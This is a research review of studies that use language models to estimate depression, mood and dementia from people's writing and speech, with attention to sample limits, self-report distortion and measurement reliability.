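Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models*, recruited 422 people online whose depression ranged from minimal to severe. Participants wrote answers to open questions about their mood, sleep, energy, appetite, concentration and similar topics, with 90 seconds and a minimum of 30 words for each answer. They also completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire that scores how often nine symptoms have bothered a person over the past two weeks, with a total from 0 to 27. They completed two other questionnaires, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the SDS for depression.

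For their main results, Onysk and Huys prompted the model Mistral-7B-OpenOrca with one open question and a participant's answer, then asked it to complete the matching multiple-choice question. The model's choices correlated with the participants' own at 0.52 to 0.84, depending on the question. When the model completed all three questionnaires from the same written answers, its estimated totals correlated with the participants' real totals at 0.73 to 0.85.

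These correlations are high partly because Onysk and Huys based the open questions on the PHQ-9, so a participant who had just written about being tired had nearly answered its question about tiredness. The model's choices varied most when participants did not have a symptom, perhaps because people seldom write that something is not bothering them. Much more of this information would be missing when people vent, since someone complaining about a landlord is unlikely to add that they are sleeping well.

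Onysk and Huys also trained a ridge regression on hidden states to predict four groups of related symptoms, which they had derived from the SDS. For each participant, they averaged the states at the last token of each question and answer, then reduced the result to 221 principal components. They trained on 283 people and tested on 97 others. The regression predicted hopelessness and apathy quite well, along with physical and emotional distress, but did less well on cognitive functioning and on appetite and weight. The cognitive group is the closest of the four to temporary impairment, since it includes statements such as "My mind is as clear as it used to be". The questionnaire defined that group poorly, which may explain the weaker result.

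The later version of the study has 1,257 participants in two experiments. The first, with 704 people, repeats the questionnaire study with more models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It also replaces the ridge regression with a supervised sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few active features and learns to predict the PHQ-9 scores from them. The second experiment, with 553 people, changed participants' moods and measured the effect on their writing.

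### Mental health chats and everyday messages

The study closest to venting is *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026), which used conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by the company the researchers work for. They analyzed 3,953 users who had completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, before their first conversation. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B to predict each user's score from the first week of chat, typically about 80 messages. On 422 other users, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.67. The predictions were off by an average of 4.0 points, while predicting the average score for everyone would probably have been off by about 5.

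The model was least accurate for people with few symptoms. Of the 29 test users whose questionnaires showed minimal depression, it placed one in the right category and 18 in the next one up. It also underestimated many severe cases. Regression models often err toward the middle like this, and the sample made the problem worse at the low end because 82 percent of users scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for possible depression.

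At that threshold, the model detected 92 percent of the users above it and correctly ruled out 64 percent of those below it. In a population with less depression, a much larger share of the people it flagged would be false positives. *DepressLLM* (2025), which fine-tuned a model on spoken accounts of happy and distressing memories, had a main sample of 3,699 people, of whom 15 percent scored 10 or more. At the same rates, only about 31 percent of the people flagged in such a group would be flagged correctly.

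How directly people write about their symptoms seems to matter a great deal:

| Text | Method | Correlation with questionnaire scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about symptoms (Onysk and Huys) | Prompting | 0.73–0.85 |
| Two weeks of messages about current feelings (Singh and colleagues) | Ridge regression on hidden states of Llama 3 8B | 0.70 |
| First week of mental health chats (Tieleman and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 0.67 |
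| Facebook posts and text messages (earlier studies cited by Tieleman and colleagues) | Various | 0.29–0.39 |

The samples differ, so the exact order means little, but the gap between the last row and the others is large. A message about a delayed parcel probably has more in common with a Facebook post than with an answer about sleep and appetite. In one of the Facebook studies, the correlation was 0.39 when the model was trained and tested on white participants but only 0.13 for Black participants, so a probe may not work equally well for everyone.

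A model trained on clinical labels can still learn the wrong clues. Tieleman and colleagues cite research on a widely used set of depression interviews in which many models owed their accuracy to the interviewer's scripted questions instead of the participants' answers. A chatbot's replies could cause the same problem. If a transcript includes a crisis line's number, a model can infer that the user is in trouble without using anything the user wrote.

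Direct evidence from hidden states is more limited. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, found that one direction at layer 21 separated depressive from non-depressive text with an AUROC of 0.789. They suggest using this direction as a first filter, so that a tool measures individual symptoms only in depressive text.

### Passing moods and lasting traits

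*Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* ran a stricter test on data from the 120 service workers in Singh and colleagues' study. It used ridge regression to predict how pleasant (valence) and how energetic (arousal) the workers felt, and never put the same person's texts in both the training and test data. It did the same with 1,837 essays by 180 other people, who responded to news articles and rated their own empathy and distress.

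The table shows correlations for hidden states averaged over all the tokens in a text. GPT-2 is a small, older language model. HaRT is a similar model that also keeps a running summary of what the same author wrote earlier.

| Self-rating | Single texts, GPT-2 | Single texts, HaRT | Each person's average, GPT-2 | Each person's average, HaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
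| Arousal | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Distress | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The results for valence are good evidence that hidden states carry information about how people outside the training data say they feel. The results for empathy and distress are harder to interpret, because a regression could predict these scores well from which article a person read, even when the training and test sets share no writers. For example, an article about a famine will upset most readers more than one about a minor accident.

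Used alone, HaRT's running summary of the author predicted people's average ratings less well than the averaged token states did, although the summary might seem the natural place to look for a user model. The mean correlation across the four ratings was 0.38 for the summary and 0.60 for the token states.

The test also shows that Singh and colleagues' BERT model can't have gained much on single messages by recognizing individual workers, which was a concern with their models. BERT's correlation with valence was 0.61 when each worker's texts stayed on one side of the split and 0.60 in Singh and colleagues' analysis. Its correlation with arousal was 0.35 in both.

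To compare passing states with stable traits, Singh and colleagues report results for 43 psychological variables, made up of 19 measures counted at up to three time scales: single messages, two-week periods and the whole two years. They estimated each measure's stability by correlating the same people's scores at different times. The correlation was 0.31 for valence from one message to the next, 0.74 for the PHQ-9 from one two-week period to another, and almost 1 for age.

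Singh and colleagues conclude that models tend to predict stable characteristics better. The pattern is clear for some methods, such as prompting Llama 3 8B with a few examples, where the average correlation rose from 0.35 for the least stable measures to 0.48 for the most stable. For regressions on the same model's hidden states, the average rose only from 0.34 to 0.36.

Stable characteristics are not always easier to read from text. Over two-week periods, predictions from the regression on Llama's hidden states correlated at 0.70 with depression, but only at 0.23 with age, which is much more stable, and at 0.07 with openness to experience, a personality trait. The workers were describing how they felt, so their messages contained more about depression than about age or openness. Cognitive ability is also stable, but a probe for it may fail on venting text because people who are venting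 rarely have to show how well they can reason.

### Detecting dementia from speech

Most research that compares language with measured cognition uses the Cookie Theft task, in which a person describes a drawing of a boy taking cookies while a sink overflows. Researchers transcribe the description and try to predict from it whether the speaker has dementia. The main source of recordings is the Pitt corpus, which covers both healthy older people and patients.

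| Study | Method | What the model received | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, with probes to examine it | Transcripts of picture descriptions, interviews and life stories | F1 of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.63 |
| Xu and colleagues | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained a classifier on its ratings | Transcripts of picture descriptions | 85% accuracy, two categories |
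| Peled-Cohen and colleagues | Prompted three models | Transcripts of picture descriptions | Detected 60% of dementia cases |
| Cui and colleagues | Fine-tuned a speech model | English recordings of picture descriptions | 89% accuracy, two categories |
| Cui and colleagues | Fine-tuned a speech model | New Chinese recordings of four tasks | 51–64% accuracy, three categories |

Only Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026), in *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, trained linear probes on a language model's hidden states. They used the probes to examine how fine-tuning changed the representation of individual words, so the results apply more to a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease than to an ordinary chatbot. Before fine-tuning, Llama classified 78 percent of the Pitt transcripts correctly, but its F1 was only 0.44. Labeling every speaker as having Alzheimer's would produce almost exactly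 the same scores, since about four fifths of the transcripts came from patients.

The result for life stories is based on only nine people with Alzheimer's, and holding back a fifth of the data leaves about two of them for testing. The Pitt transcripts also include a transcriber's marks for repeated words, corrections and filled pauses. Keeping these marks in the training data improved the model's results, but chat messages don't have them.

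Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, asked Claude to rate seven aspects of each description, such as whether it covered the important parts of the picture and made clear who "he" and "she" referred to. A classifier trained on these ratings correctly classified 41 of 48 new people, missing 5 of the 24 patients and wrongly flagging 2 of the 24 healthy people. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for accuracy is wide, from 73 to 93 percent.

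They also tried to apply the method to a group in Wisconsin. Privacy rules kept them from sending those transcripts to Claude, so they trained a simpler model to reproduce its ratings. On the Pitt data, Claude's ratings had correlations of 0.39 to 0.65 in absolute value with a standard cognitive test, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE). In Wisconsin, the simpler model's ratings reached only 0.18 to 0.27. Using a simpler model may partly explain the drop, but the Wisconsin patients were also less impaired, averaging 25.8 out of 30 on the MMSE compared with 19.7 for the Pitt patients. The method may therefore be of little use for mild cases, even if it works on obvious ones.

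Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, found a similar drop in accuracy, from 89 percent on English recordings to between 51 and 64 percent on a new sample of 166 people in Beijing. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the Beijing model sorted people into three groups (normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia-level impairment), so guessing would be right about a third of the time instead of half. The labels also came from two short screening tests, not from diagnoses. Training on several datasets together improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on two picture tasks that the model had not been trained on, but lowered it slightly on an animal-naming task. None of these tests used a completely separate group of people from another study.

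Models that judge dementia without special training often miss it. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to read 514 picture descriptions and judge whether each speaker was healthy. By majority verdict, the models detected 60 percent of the 283 people with a diagnosis, and 70 percent of their errors were missed cases. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 68 percent, compared with 55 percent for always answering "dementia". People without medical training detected a similar share of the diagnosed cases, 57 percent.

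The models relied heavily on fluency. Hesitations and broken-off phrases raised the odds of a dementia verdict almost ninefold. Where the models' verdicts differed from those of both the doctors and the human readers, the models always labelled a text "healthy" if it lacked problems such as hesitation, repetition or grammatical errors. A chatbot that judged users this way would tend to overlook a person who still writes smoothly but has begun to forget things.

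### From a picture description to a venting message

These studies provide little evidence about the cognitive ability of someone who is venting, even when their accuracy is high. Researchers can check a speaker's description against the picture, so if the speaker doesn't mention the overflowing sink, the omission may indicate a problem with attention or planning. But nobody has a list of what a complaint about a manager should contain, so a missing detail could mean forgetfulness, discretion or a lack of interest.

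The tests also separate ill people from healthy ones but hardly measure differences in ability among the healthy. In the Pitt data that Xu and colleagues used, the healthy group had an average MMSE score of 29.1 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Some people in that group surely reasoned much better than others, but their scores were nearly the same. Training on these labels therefore does not reward a model for distinguishing an excellent reasoner from an average one, let alone for doing so among 25-year-olds.

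Typed messages also lack some of the clues in speech. Users can delete a false start before sending a message, and a spelling checker may correct other errors. In Cui and colleagues' study, a text model using automatic transcripts of the English recordings was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the speech model. Some of that difference probably comes from pauses and intonation, which typed messages also lack.

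In the task closest to an ordinary chat, the Beijing participants talked for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health. This task gave the best result of the four, at 64 percent, which is encouraging for research on natural conversation. Cui and colleagues suggest that free speech leaves more room for individual differences to appear. However, they screened volunteers for psychiatric conditions, so the sample may include few people in serious distress, and the study can't show whether a model would mistake distress for cognitive decline.

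### When people write more or less than they feel

A questionnaire provides information from outside the text, but it still depends on what people choose to report. Tieleman and colleagues had a language model check whether users' conversations contradicted their PHQ-9 scores. It found clear contradictions for 10 percent of users overall and 33 percent of those with minimal scores. Some of these people may have rushed through the form, since 7 percent of users gave the same answer to every question. Others may have played down their symptoms on the form or exaggerated them in the chat, so a contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which account was true.

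Someone who hides their feelings from a chatbot may also hide them on a questionnaire. A prediction based on the chat would then match the questionnaire and be scored as correct, even though it was wrong. A high correlation with self-reports therefore can't rule out that the predictions reflect how people want to appear rather than how they feel.

Onysk and Huys' second experiment gives the clearest evidence that the emotion people express can differ from the emotion they feel. Participants listened to cheerful or gloomy diary entries, typed them out from memory, and then wrote about 100 words in the same frame of mind. Half continued the diarist's story, and the others drew on their own lives. Onysk and Huys then compared the cheerful and gloomy groups on several measures, accounting for how depressed participants were at the start.

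The groups' diary texts differed by about 1.8 standard deviations on the autoencoder's measure of depressed mood, while their ratings of how happy they felt at that moment differed by about 0.9. Both figures are rough conversions of the results. The exercise changed how people felt, and those who wrote gloomier texts tended to report a larger drop in mood. But it changed their writing more, because they were following instructions about what to write. A tool that treated these diaries as sincere messages would overestimate how unhappy many of the writers were.

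Afterward, both groups reread what they had written earlier about their own mood and energy and described it again in a more positive way. Their new texts scored as less depressed, and the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the gloomy group had just become less happy than the cheerful group. People who pretend to a friend or a chatbot that they feel better than they do are doing something similar without a researcher's instructions, and a probe has only what they write to work with.

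### When an able person writes badly

Distress and tiredness can affect the features of writing that researchers use to measure cognition. A person who has slept for two hours and just had an argument might write, "I can't even, it's just the thing with the rent again, I can't." The message is vague and repetitive and contains an unfinished phrase. Peled-Cohen and colleagues found that vague language was associated with both dementia diagnoses and the models' judgments. These signs may be misleading in a message like this one, even if they are useful when someone calmly describes a picture.

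Informal language can lead to the same mistake about a person who is neither tired nor upset. In a study by Xu and colleagues, speech-language specialists reviewed Claude's ratings and noted that it had treated expressions such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment. It also marked people down for not describing what the characters in the picture were thinking, although the instructions hadn't asked for this.

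Standard depression scores don't separate emotional state from cognitive ability. Three of the nine PHQ-9 questions ask about tiredness, trouble concentrating, and moving or speaking unusually slowly. A person with high cognitive ability can score up to 9 of the 27 points on these questions alone. Self-reported concentration can't replace a reasoning test, because a depressed person may feel unable to concentrate while performing normally.

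The people with the greatest difficulty may be missing from the data. Onysk and Huys point out that someone with very severe depression may lack the energy to write a detailed answer. They excluded people who wrote fewer than 30 words, which was reasonable for their purpose but would remove some of the cases that matter most here. Tieleman and colleagues cite research in which people who were more depressed at the start left remote studies earlier, so a probe's accuracy on the remaining participants may not apply to those who dropped out.

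### How imperfect measures limit the correlation

Even a perfect understanding of a text wouldn't produce a correlation of 1 with a questionnaire, because both scores contain random error. A person might misread a question, or happen to mention a bad day in one message and not in the next. Psychologists describe this with a measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences instead of error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the real scores, then:

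observed correlation = real correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The real correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest observed correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the readings from text have a reliability of 0.7, that limit is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a real one of about 0.80. A researcher who compared 0.60 with 1 would underestimate how closely the condition measured by the questionnaire is related to the one read from text, although the readings themselves would still contain errors.

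Researchers often estimate reliability from the correlation between ratings on two occasions, but that correlation also falls when the condition itself changes. Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 for valence from one message to the next. If that were the reliability of the ratings, no reading from text could have a correlation with them above √0.31, or 0.56. But regressions on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B reached 0.59, and those on the hidden states of DeBERTa-large reached 0.65. The ratings differed between occasions mostly because people's moods had changed, not because the ratings were wrong.

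The comparison is more useful for depression, which changes more slowly. The PHQ-9's correlation of 0.74 between two-week periods would limit a perfectly reliable reading to a correlation of 0.86, and the real limit is probably higher because some people's depression did change. Tieleman and colleagues' correlation of 0.67 is well below that, so errors in the questionnaire are unlikely to explain all of the model's mistakes. However, the 0.74 came from a different group of people and might not be the same for Tieleman and colleagues' users.

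The formula also fails when the same event affects both measures. After Onysk and Huys' mood exercise, which lasted only minutes, the gloomy group rated themselves about 0.2 standard deviations more depressed over the past two weeks. If people write a message and complete a questionnaire in one sitting, a bad morning can make both look worse. The errors in the two measures are then correlated, which can push the correlation between the measures above the supposed limit. Consistent exaggeration has the same effect and also makes both measures look more reliable.

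Averaging readings from several messages reduces random error. If a reading from one message has a reliability of 0.4, the average from four comparable messages has a reliability of 4 × 0.4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or 0.73. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, the limit on the correlation between the reading and the questionnaire rises from 0.57 to 0.76. Averaging only improves measurement of what stays the same across the messages. Singh and colleagues found that, for Llama 3 8B, the correlation for valence rose from 0.59 for single messages to 0.79 for two-week averages, but the correlation for arousal fell from 0.36 to 0.29. A tool that averages two weeks of messages may estimate a person's usual mood better but be more likely to miss a change on a particular night.
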